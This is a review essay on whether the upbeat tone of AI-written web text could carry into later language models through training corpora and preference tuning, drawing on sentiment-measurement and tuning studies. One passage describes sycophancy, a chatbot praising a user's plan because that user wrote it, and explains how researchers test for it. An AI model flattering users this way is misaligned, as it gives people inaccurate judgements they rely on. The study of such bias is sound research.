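# Positive Tone in AI-Written Web Text and Its Effect on Later Language Models

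## How a model's tone could pass to later models

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers have reported that the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write more cheerfully than people do. Much of their text ends up on public web pages, which developers collect to train new models. Today's models might therefore pass their cheerful tone to later models, though it could fade or change at any of several stages in this process.

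### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

Developers start with a training corpus, a very large collection of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, names Common Crawl as one of the main sources. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Developers add computer code, digitized books and other selected material, and they stop collecting at a cut-off date. The model then works through the corpus, predicting each word from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that came next in the text become slightly more probable.

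The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given the opening of an angry letter, it will tend to continue in an angry tone. It learns its probabilities from the corpus, so if product descriptions there become more gushing, a model trained on them becomes more likely to continue a product description in that tone.

A training corpus may differ in tone from the web as a whole, because developers filter the pages they use. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to train OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, came from a collection that was cleaned, stripped of duplicates, and then limited to the top 10 percent of pages as ranked by an automatic quality classifier. A filter like this might favour polished, upbeat prose, or it might remove much of it.

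A base model makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a process called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documented the whole training sequence for the next family in the same line. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by two shorter stages on more specialized text. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning came next, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

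Preference tuning is the training stage that most people suspect of causing the cheerful tone. Typically, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less so, either directly from the pairs or through a reward model, a second program that learns to score answers as the judges would. If judges pick the warmer of two equally correct answers slightly more often than not, training can make the model warmer even though no judge asked for cheerfulness. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for their chat model to encourage concise answers, and the model stayed concise through the reinforcement learning that followed. Preference data can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's style, although in this case the developers wanted the change.

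People then publish the tuned model's text on the web. A shop owner, for example, might ask for a product description, try three versions and paste in the one that sounds best. Such choices can strengthen or weaken the model's tone. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They concluded that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones, because the crawlable web is a main input for training. This conclusion is an inference, since they measured how common AI text is but not its tone or its effect on any later model.

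Common Crawl archives those pages, and the cycle repeats with a later model whose corpus contains text by earlier ones. Its developers then post-train it, which may mask or strengthen whatever tone the corpus gave it. Model-written text can also reach a base model without being posted online. For the second stage of base training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces", the step-by-step working that reasoning models write before they answer.

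### Measuring how positive a text is

Valence is how positive or negative the feeling expressed in a text is. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people to rate the text, but nobody can do that for millions of web pages. Most studies instead use a sentiment score, a program's estimate of valence.

Some programs measure tone with word lists. To build a widely used one called VADER, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each from −4 to +4. They kept about 7,500 items on which the raters roughly agreed and whose average rating was not zero. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A handful of rules then adjust the ratings for context. An exclamation mark strengthens the feeling by about 0.3 points, a word such as "extremely" does much the same, and words after "but" count for more than those before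 it. The program also checks the three words before each listed word for a negation such as "isn't". The final score lies between −1 and +1. On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.88 with the average verdict of 20 human raters, about as closely as one individual rater's did. However, Hutto and Gilbert built VADER for tweets, which are rather different from long, smoothly written web articles.

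Trained classifiers work from examples. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, trained a small language model to tell favourable reviews of restaurants, hotels, films and products from unfavourable ones, using the star ratings as labels. It correctly classified 94 to 98 percent of reviews it had not seen. A classifier can take account of whole sentences, which a word list mostly cannot. But this one learned how satisfied customers write, and its inner workings are much harder to inspect than a list.

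An invented pair of sentences shows where both methods can go wrong:

- From May the library will open six days a week instead of seven.
- From May our great library team will welcome you six days a week instead of seven!

Both sentences report the same cut in opening hours. VADER's word list gives "great" 3.1 points, and the exclamation mark strengthens it, so the second sentence scores higher although the facts are the same. In a classifier trained on reviews, most of the training examples of "great" and "welcome" would come from happy customers, so the classifier could easily label the second sentence as good news because of its promotional wording.

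Counting words also errs in the other direction, by missing a lot of indirect criticism. Aithal and Tan found that even negative reviews contain more positive than negative words, partly because people complain by denying something nice, as when they call food "not great" or the argument in a scientific paper "not convincing". Only 11.3 percent of the positive words in negative reviews directly follow a negation, yet Aithal and Tan's classifiers rated an average of 65.2 percent of the sentences containing positive words as negative. Jacobs, Herrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature*, cite older data in which the valence of the words explained only 30 to 60 percent of the variation in how readers rated whole sentences.

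A few very common words can also distort the total. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compared word-list scores for US counties with Gallup surveys of how people there said they felt. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words counted by LIWC, a popular word list, and people used them more in places with lower reported well-being. LIWC's score had a correlation of −0.13 with surveyed happiness. Removing the very frequent words changed this to +0.13, which is still weak but has the right sign.

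A text's word-list score for positive tone can rise because the writer adds cheerful words or because the writer leaves out grim ones. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, reports that the verb "hate", phrases such as "felt sick" and rude expressions are rarer in AI text than in human text. A model that only avoids such language would score as more positive on a word list without sounding especially happy to a reader.

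### Human language leans positive too

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often, in greater variety and more easily than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. In the largest test of it, *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the most frequent words from 24 collections of books, news, tweets, film subtitles, song lyrics and other text in ten languages. They paid native speakers to rate each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), collecting 50 ratings per word and about five million in all. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in every collection. The researchers add that this is a property of language as a whole and that many individual texts, including stretches of *Moby Dick*, fall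 below neutral.

Critics suspected that the survey itself produced part of the effect. David Garcia and colleagues pointed out that the rating scale used cartoon faces, which might have led people to give higher ratings, and compared the results with a rival set of ratings. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, answered that the medians for the words the two surveys share differ by only 0.07 points on the nine-point scale, and that raters scored words like "the" and "of" almost exactly neutral. This answers the objection about cartoon faces well. It is weaker against another objection, which Aithal and Tan credit to a reviewer of their paper, that people who see a word on its own may assume its nicest meaning. "The" has no nicer meaning to assume, and a rival survey that also shows words in isolation would have the same bias.

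Still, the lean towards positive words probably does not come from the ratings alone. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, started with word lists they had checked were emotionally neutral overall, and found that people use the positive words in them more often. The apparent size of the lean depends on how words are counted, and Warriner and Kuperman (2014), in *Affective biases in English are bi-dimensional*, show that the pattern changes drastically between counting each distinct word once and counting every use of it. The nature of the lean is also open to argument. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, reanalysed ratings of some 20,000 English words and concluded that the basic tendency is towards *safe* words, those low in danger, and that the positive lean is one side of it. If so, calm and inoffensive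 prose would score as positive almost automatically.

The baseline for measuring positivity bias is therefore the sentiment score of human text, not zero. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average VADER scores per sentence of 0.135 for its human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. The gap from the human score is 0.125 for GPT-4o but only 0.011 for Gemma. The choice of comparison text matters just as much, because adverts will look upbeat beside newspaper reports whether people or AI wrote them.

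### Cheerfulness, flattery, generosity and optimism

People use "positive" for several habits that need not occur together. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan for a café. The reply may use cheerful wording, such as "lovely" and "exciting", and still conclude that the rent is too high. Sentiment scores detect this habit best. The chatbot shows sycophancy, or flattery of the user, if it praises the plan because the person asking wrote it, and finds more faults when the same person attributes it to a rival. It shows favourable judgement if it gives nearly every plan a high mark, whoever wrote it. It overestimates success if it puts the café's chance of surviving five years at 80 percent when only half of such cafés do. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

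Flattery, generous marking and overestimated success each require a different test. Researchers can detect flattery by changing the supposed author of a plan while keeping the plan the same. They can detect generous marking by comparing a model's marks with those of experienced judges, but they can detect overestimated success only by comparing its forecasts with what happened to real cafés. A sentiment score can't replace any of these tests. "Sadly the kitchen is dreadful, but the café has a 95 percent chance of success" sounds gloomy but may be a wildly optimistic forecast, and a cheerful sentence can just as easily contain a pessimistic one. Most large-scale evidence about AI text concerns wording, while most of the possible harm lies in bad judgement and bad forecasts, so arguments that move from one to the other need careful checking.

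### The chain of claims

For an upbeat tone to pass from today's models to later ones in the way people fear, the evidence has to support five claims:

1. AI text is more upbeat than human text of the same kind.
2. Preference tuning makes it so.
3. There is enough of this text online to make the web as a whole more upbeat.
4. Training corpora inherit that shift after developers have filtered the pages.
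5. Successor models change as a result, and their own post-training does not undo the change.

The effect shrinks when AI text is mixed with human text. If AI text scored 0.125 higher on VADER than the human text it replaced, as GPT-4o's did, and made up 24 percent of a corpus, the corpus average would rise by only 0.03.

Upbeat text would spread just as well if something other than tuning caused its tone, but the cause matters over several generations of models. A base model that simply reproduces its corpus has no obvious reason to become more cheerful than the corpus. If each generation inherits a slightly more cheerful corpus and then goes through tuning that pushes the tone in the same direction, the tone could keep getting more positive rather than shifting once and staying there. This accumulation would be different from model collapse, the loss of diversity or quality in models repeatedly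 trained on model output.

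## Is AI writing more upbeat than human writing?

Researchers usually compare the tone of AI and human writing by giving a model the title or opening of something a person wrote and asking for its own version. The results vary a lot by type of writing. The gap looks largest in fiction, where researchers have examined plot as well as wording.

### Stories

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared human-written film plots with GPT-4's. They collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out the best-known ones because GPT-4 might have been trained on them. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis for each film, given the genre and a reworded title and opening situation. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes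 rise and fall, with three people reading each one.

GPT-4's plots rarely ended unhappily. "Riches to rags" plots, a steady slide from good fortune to bad, made up 14.6 percent of the human plots and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. "Oedipus" plots, in which the character falls, recovers and falls again, made up 9.3 percent of the human plots and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. Steady climbs from rags to riches were more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0 percent compared with 4.4 percent of the human plots. More than half of GPT-4's plots had the shape that was also most common among the human plots, in which someone gets into trouble and then out of it.

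Tian and colleagues also tracked the main character's feelings sentence by sentence. They had GPT-4 supply three adjectives for each sentence, then used a word list to score how positive each one was. The human stories scored lower, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. This is weaker evidence than the annotators' sorting, because GPT-4 chose the adjectives for its own stories as well as the human ones, but the two results agree.

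*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared the relationships between characters in 1,001 science-fiction stories by four models and 168 human ones from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. A classifier labelled short passages of each story as positive or negative. A relationship counted as +1 if the passages the two characters shared were positive on balance, and −1 otherwise. The average was 0.659 for GPT-4o, 0.374 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.312 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.235 for GPT-4o mini, compared with −0.061 for the human stories. So about 83 percent of relationships were positive in GPT-4o's stories, 62 percent in GPT-4o mini's and 47 percent in the human ones.

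These figures probably overstate the difference between AI and human writers. Old science fiction may be grimmer than what people write now, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a story's age from the effect of who wrote it. The method also measures the mood of scenes more than friendship, since two loyal friends who spend the story in a sinking spaceship would get −1.

These findings all come from older models. Tian and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Nonaka and Perry's models date from 2024. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that, in one collection of stories, most texts by older AI models were more predictable and positive than the human ones, but a few by Claude and GPT-4 fell close to the human range.

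The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which covers models from four families, reports that AI-written characters reach a definite conclusion more often than human-written ones. Definite conclusions can be sad, so this finding doesn't show that AI writing is more upbeat. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a more relevant study. When ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about noncitizens, they defaulted to a hero's journey with economic success and positive feeling, and gave little attention to trauma and irregular immigration status. The preference for happy plots therefore seems to have continued after GPT-4, but this evidence is second-hand, covers one subject, and includes no figure comparable to the fall from 14.6 to 1.3 percent.

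### News, reviews and expert readers

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found less fear and anger in AI-written news articles than in human-written ones, according to a survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc. The survey also notes that the larger Llama models in the study expressed more negative emotion than the smaller ones. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that AI text contains more positive emotion. The AI-written articles may contain both less fear and anger and more positive emotion, but only the added positive emotion would make them sound cheerful.

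Reviews show a different pattern. Markowitz and colleagues, again according to Terčon and Dobrovoljc, found AI-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that AI reviews scored slightly more positive on VADER, less neutral and less negative. Admiration was the dominant emotion in the AI reviews, while the human reviews expressed a wider range. Part of this gap may have little to do with tone, because some people write reviews after a bad experience, whereas a model has no experience to complain about unless the prompt supplies a complaint.

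Human readers also notice the upbeat tone, though it isn't the first thing they notice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro write 150 more from the same headlines. Five people who often used language models for writing judged whether each article was written by a human or an AI and explained why. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

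Word choice came up in 53.1 percent of the explanations, conclusions in 13.1 percent, tone in 9.3 percent and the avoidance of dark topics in 3.1 percent. The readers found the conclusions of AI articles repetitive and too optimistic. One reader complained that an article about a disease said very little about its horrors and focused on future research and hopeful quotes. The percentages cover explanations of both human and AI articles, so they don't measure how many AI articles were upbeat.

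They are more useful for showing where in a text the optimism appears. The guide that Russell and colleagues compiled from their readers' notes describes AI text as written to lift the reader's mood, especially towards the conclusion, and Tian and colleagues found their widest gap in the second half of the story. A sentiment score for a whole document would largely hide this pattern, because one very positive paragraph at the end of ten barely changes the average, even though it may be the one that people remember.

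### Results that point the other way

Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed 44 studies and concluded that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, and that studies disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. Their survey therefore does not support a general positivity bias. It deserves weight as the broadest review of the subject, but it offers little evidence for either conclusion. They cite three studies for the first, including one of tweets and one of answers to questions, and three for the second. About 57 percent of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model now several generations old.

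More neutral text can also be more positive on average. Suppose that 30 of 100 human sentences are positive, 50 neutral and 20 negative, and that a model writes the same thing but makes 15 of the negative sentences neutral. The model's version has 65 neutral sentences and only 5 negative ones, so it is more positive on average. If the model had made 15 of the positive sentences neutral instead, the average would have gone down. We therefore need to know the tone of the human text before we can tell whether a more neutral version is more positive or more negative on average.

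The most direct counterexample is a study of essays. *Decoding AI and Human Authorship* (Akinwande, Adeliyi and Yussuph, 2024) scored the tone of 62,768 human essays and 37,232 AI essays from a public collection. Both groups leaned positive, with most scores near 0.1, and the researchers judged the human essays slightly more positive. They based this on the shape of a graph, without giving averages or a statistical test, and they don't name the models that wrote the AI essays. Their first reason is that the human curve has a higher peak, but a higher peak in the same place means only that more essays scored about 0.1. If the graph counts essays, the 25,000 extra human essays would explain this. Their second reason, a small bump in the human scores near 0.2, is better evidence but still weak. The study is decent evidence that the two groups are similar in tone, but it gives little support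 for the claim that human writing is more positive.

Some of the disagreement between studies must come from their choice of model. In Nonaka and Perry's stories, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (0.42) is larger than the gap between GPT-4o mini and the human writers (0.30). The VADER scores mentioned earlier also differed far more between GPT-4o and Gemma than between Gemma and human text.

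Researchers have tested the effect of the prompt much less. Only nine of the 44 studies in the survey used more than one prompt, and none focused on how the language changed between prompts. Prompts clearly can matter, since Tian and colleagues got plots that were 45 percent more diverse when their prompts mentioned the shapes a story can take. So the happy endings are at least partly a default that appears when the prompt doesn't ask for something else. Prompting matters less for web text, because most people who want a blog post presumably don't specify its emotional arc.

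Genre looks like a better explanation than either, although few researchers have compared genres within a single study. The clearest shifts toward a positive tone are in stories and news, where people write about misfortune. The essays in Akinwande and colleagues' collection, which include letters to teachers and a senator, were already mildly positive, so there was much less room for a more positive tone.

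### When models rewrite human text

Much AI text starts as a human draft. Comparing the draft with the AI version is a cleaner test of tone because the subject and the writer's opinion are already fixed. Two teams tested models on the same essays about self-driving cars, which 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The teams reached opposite conclusions about tone.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku revise the essays, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' revisions usually changed the share of each kind of emotional word by less than 5 percent. The models raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and the share of negative words by 24 to 38 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to recast arguments in more optimistic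 terms.

The word counts only modestly support that reading. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and words such as "the" and "this" by 25 to 50 percent. This makes the remaining words, including emotional ones, a larger share of the text, so part of the rise in both positive and negative words comes from denser prose. The ratio of positive to negative words is a better guide, and it rose by only about a tenth if the low ends of the two ranges belong together and so do the high ends.

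Their examples are more persuasive than their counts. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked only to correct the grammar, claude-haiku reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but made it more hopeful by adding "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The argument no longer made sense, because the new reason did not support the conclusion.

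In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) used the same essays along with other student essays and some very short arguments in English and German. They asked open models, mostly from 2024, to improve the arguments. They looked for a positivity bias in the output of the strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1, and found none. On a scale from −100 to +100 percent, average sentiment fell from +13.18 to +11.39. Sentiment dropped by more than a fifth in 46.16 percent of the texts and rose by more than a fifth in 27.44 percent.

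Huber and Niklaus rightly rely on the median change in sentiment, which was −14.59 percent, and conclude that the model made the texts more neutral. The average change was +628.55 percent, which would suggest a large shift in the other direction, but some originals scored almost exactly zero, so even a small change in their scores was enormous in percentage terms.

The two teams probably got conflicting results partly because they measured tone differently. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, while Huber and Niklaus used a program that gives one net score. But the teams also used different models and instructions, and no one has run both measures on both sets of rewrites. That experiment would be easy and would resolve much of the uncertainty about why the results differ.

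Huber and Niklaus's results suggest another explanation, that models pull text towards a mild, polite tone from wherever it starts. The English texts were mildly positive before the rewriting and became less so, while the short German arguments leaned slightly negative and shifted strongly towards the positive. The German texts were scored with a different sentiment program, so this is only weak evidence on its own.

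Emails better support the idea that AI writing is more upbeat. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), model rewrites moved human emails towards high formality and high empathy, and the emails furthest from that combination changed the most. Many of the human emails sounded curt or annoyed, and the models made them courteous, which would probably raise their sentiment scores.

Rewriting can also change a text's stance, meaning which side it takes and how firmly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including gpt-5.6-luna, to improve human posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and discarded rewrites that had switched sides. The models still shifted the scores. Topics in the main test included feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton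 and Donald Trump, and Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

A general tendency to avoid sounding hostile would explain why the models favoured both Clinton and Trump better than a political bias would. It may also have affected the measurement. The scoring programs compared each post with typical human posts for and against the topic, so if people who oppose something tend to write angrily, a calmer post would look more favourable even if its opinion had not changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that their scores respond to real changes of opinion by instructing the models to take various ideological viewpoints, but this does not rule out an effect of tone. Atheism remains an exception, because the models tended to make posts about it less favourable even though they described it favourably when asked directly.

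One trial suggests that language models push people's writing towards the inoffensive more than the cheerful. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use gpt-4o-mini. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher than among people without access. Participants with access chose how much to rely on the model, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

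### Where the claim holds

The evidence does not support the claim that AI text is more positive everywhere. The clearest counterexamples are essays and arguments, where one large comparison found hardly any difference and the two studies of rewritten essays disagree. The evidence better supports the claim that AI text is less negative, which fits the findings on stories, news articles and reviews. However, the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study used more negative words than the students did, and denser prose may not fully explain the difference.

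AI text is more positive than human text in some genres, but not in all of them. The difference is large in fiction, at least for models up to 2024, and small in reviews. In news, it seems to come at least partly from a lack of fear and anger. A tendency towards mild politeness would explain most of this pattern, because it would make grim writing more positive and change pleasant writing little. Reviews fit this explanation less well, since customers' reviews are often favourable already and the AI versions were still slightly more so.

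If that explanation is right, the gap in tone between AI and human writing varies with the kind of text, so the effect on the web depends on what the AI text replaces. A model may barely change the tone of a shop's product descriptions, which people already wrote to sound cheerful, but it would change the tone of complaints, obituaries or accounts of illness much more.

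## Does preference tuning cause the upbeat tone?

Preference tuning can make a model more cheerful, since developers can use it to reward almost any tone. It is less clear whether it explains the tone of today's chatbots. Judges seem to like warm answers somewhat more than neutral ones. But most studies that compare models before and after tuning measured style or opinions. The few that measured emotion found clearer evidence of a drop in conflict and distress than of a rise in cheerfulness.

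### How tuning can exaggerate a mild preference

Preference tuning usually relies on a reward model, a program that learns to score answers as judges would. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers fit the model to judges' choices, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often judges prefer one to the other. The usual formula, Bradley-Terry, predicts that judges pick each answer half the time when the scores are equal, and pick the higher-scoring answer 62 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5.

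The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With no limit on this, the model could end up repeating whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. They call the strength of the penalty beta, or β. Training tries to maximise the average, over the model's answers, of this quantity:

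reward − β × log(tuned probability ÷ original probability)

At the optimum, the quantity is the same for every possible answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability towards the first would raise the average. Solving for the tuned probability gives:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is used here because the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The expression exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power x. In the simplest case, the original probabilities come from the base model, but in practice they usually come from the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers.

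Suppose a base model ends half its stories happily, and the reward is 0.5 higher for a happy ending than for a sad one. If β is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of a happy ending by exp(1), or 2.72. The odds go from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so 73 percent of the stories end happily. If β is 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(2), or 7.39, and the share is 88 percent.

In both cases the model becomes more one-sided than its judges, who prefer the happy ending only 62 percent of the time. The model would write happy endings at that same rate if β were 1, but developers often set it much lower. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) used values from 0.05 to 0.2 when training models to write summaries. At 0.2, the model in the example would write happy endings 92 percent of the time. If β were 0.1, even judges who prefer the happy ending only 52.5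 percent of the time, a reward gap of 0.1, would lead the model to write it 73 percent of the time.

These figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, and a story's ending is only one of many things that affect its score. The result also depends on how often the model wrote happy endings before tuning. A model that started at 10 percent would reach only 23 percent in the first version of the example, because tuning reweights what the model already writes.

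Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It involves the same trade-off, with β in the same role.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) explicitly trained small models to be cheerful. They had the models continue film reviews and rewarded them for words that VADER, the word list described earlier, rates as positive. Ordinary judges don't count positive words this way. Each word's rating was divided by 5, so one more "great" earned an extra 0.62. At the β of 0.5 that they used, the formula multiplies the odds of a continuation containing that extra word by about 3.5. They had to cap the total reward because training collapsed without a limit.

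### Do judges prefer positive wording?

The clearest evidence that people prefer upbeat answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In Arena's April 2025 analysis, *Sentiment Control*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Gemini model to sort the chatbots' tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. A 64 percent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.58, slightly more than in the happy endings example.

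Voters may be rewarding expressiveness as well as positivity. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result. The analysis is also observational, so the more positive answers may have won because they were better. For example, an answer that solves the user's problem may sound more positive than one that apologises for failing to.

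Other collections of judgements show a weaker preference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in the answers that judges chose, and slightly more anger in those they rejected, but concluded that sentiment on its own had limited influence. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three datasets of human feedback and found that judges favoured politer answers in two of them, but not in general arena data. Enthusiasm was a relevant difference in only 16 to 19 percent of comparisons, so it can't have decided most of them. Given the formula, such small effects could still matter if they are consistent enough for the reward model to learn.

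Reward models mostly give higher scores to words whose sentiment suits the question, whether positive or negative. Christian and colleagues took ten reward models and scored every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words got higher scores, and "love", "wonder" and "hope" were near the top for one of the models. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words got higher scores.

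There are still two hints of a general positive lean. Among longer answers, those that stressed the question's subjectivity scored especially well when the question was about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. The best answers to the "worst" question also usually scored lower than the best answers to the "greatest" question.

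The reward models also tended to give common words higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. The researchers suspect that reward models inherit this tendency from their base models. If so, a more upbeat training corpus could affect the reward model as well as the model it scores, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Before and after tuning: style and opinion

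If tuning causes the upbeat tone, a tuned model should write more positively than its base model. For *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated texts that could be used to test this. They had base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and kept only continuations within 20 percent of the human original's length.

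Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5 percent of the tuned continuations and 9.2 percent of the base ones. The tuned continuations also shared less exact wording with a large collection of pre-2023 text. Anand and colleagues then estimated the average difference in internal activity between each tuned model and its base model, and removed that component as the tuned model wrote. For eight of the 11 tuned models, the share of text that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points.

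This is good evidence that post-training creates most of the recognisable AI style, but it shows little about how positive that style is, because a detector could flag a gloomy text as easily as a gushing one. Anand and colleagues have published their code and data, so running a sentiment program on the human, base and tuned continuations would be an easy and quite direct test. But it could not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the comparison would cover all of post-training.

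For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and tested how well models predicted what each participant did next. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a word existed and another if it didn't. This kind of prediction is further from tone than the paper's title suggests. Base models made better predictions than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap in the Qwen family grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

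None of this shows that the tuned models were more positive. Binz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on human responses from such experiments improved its predictions of new experiments, so the effect of further training depends on what developers train for.

In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer 406 survey questions as people with particular backgrounds, then compared the results with real responses. The models leaned towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer. The lean was clearest on questions about harm and questions where people like to present themselves well, with average shifts of 0.066 and 0.059 on a scale where zero matches the human answers. To find the source of this lean, the researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning increased the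 lean at four of five sizes, all except the 3-billion-parameter model.

This benevolence bias concerns opinions, and a model can choose the kindest option on a questionnaire without using cheerful words. The category nearest to tone, which the researchers call emotional softening, shifted by an average of only 0.001. Li, Wang and colleagues say they tested 18 models, but their results table lists 23. Averaging all 23 rows gives 0.004, also close to zero. The study supports the idea that tuning makes models more agreeable, but not that it makes them more cheerful.

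### Before and after tuning: emotion

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, come closest to measuring tone at each stage of training. They cut off human stories at four different points and had four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning. A classifier then labelled the main emotion of each sentence. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the approximate shares of sentences were:

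| Emotion | Human writers | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Warmth and sadness stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, so tuning made the stories calmer without making them much warmer. A sentiment program would probably still score the tuned stories as more positive than the base model's because they contain much less conflict, but the researchers measured categories of emotion, not valence.

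The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors did, so tuning first brought it closer to their level and then took it below. How far below seems to depend on the model. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the combined share of conflict and surprise was 41 percent for the human authors. Tuning lowered that share to about 20 percent in OLMo, but only to between 33 and 39 percent in versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

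Preference tuning probably did not cause all of this. Li, Zhu and colleagues also measured how much writing style varied from story to story. The base model's variation was about six times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times the human level after supervised fine-tuning and to about half after DPO, so most of the narrowing came before preference tuning. The prompts may explain part of the first drop, because the base model received only the story's opening, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it.

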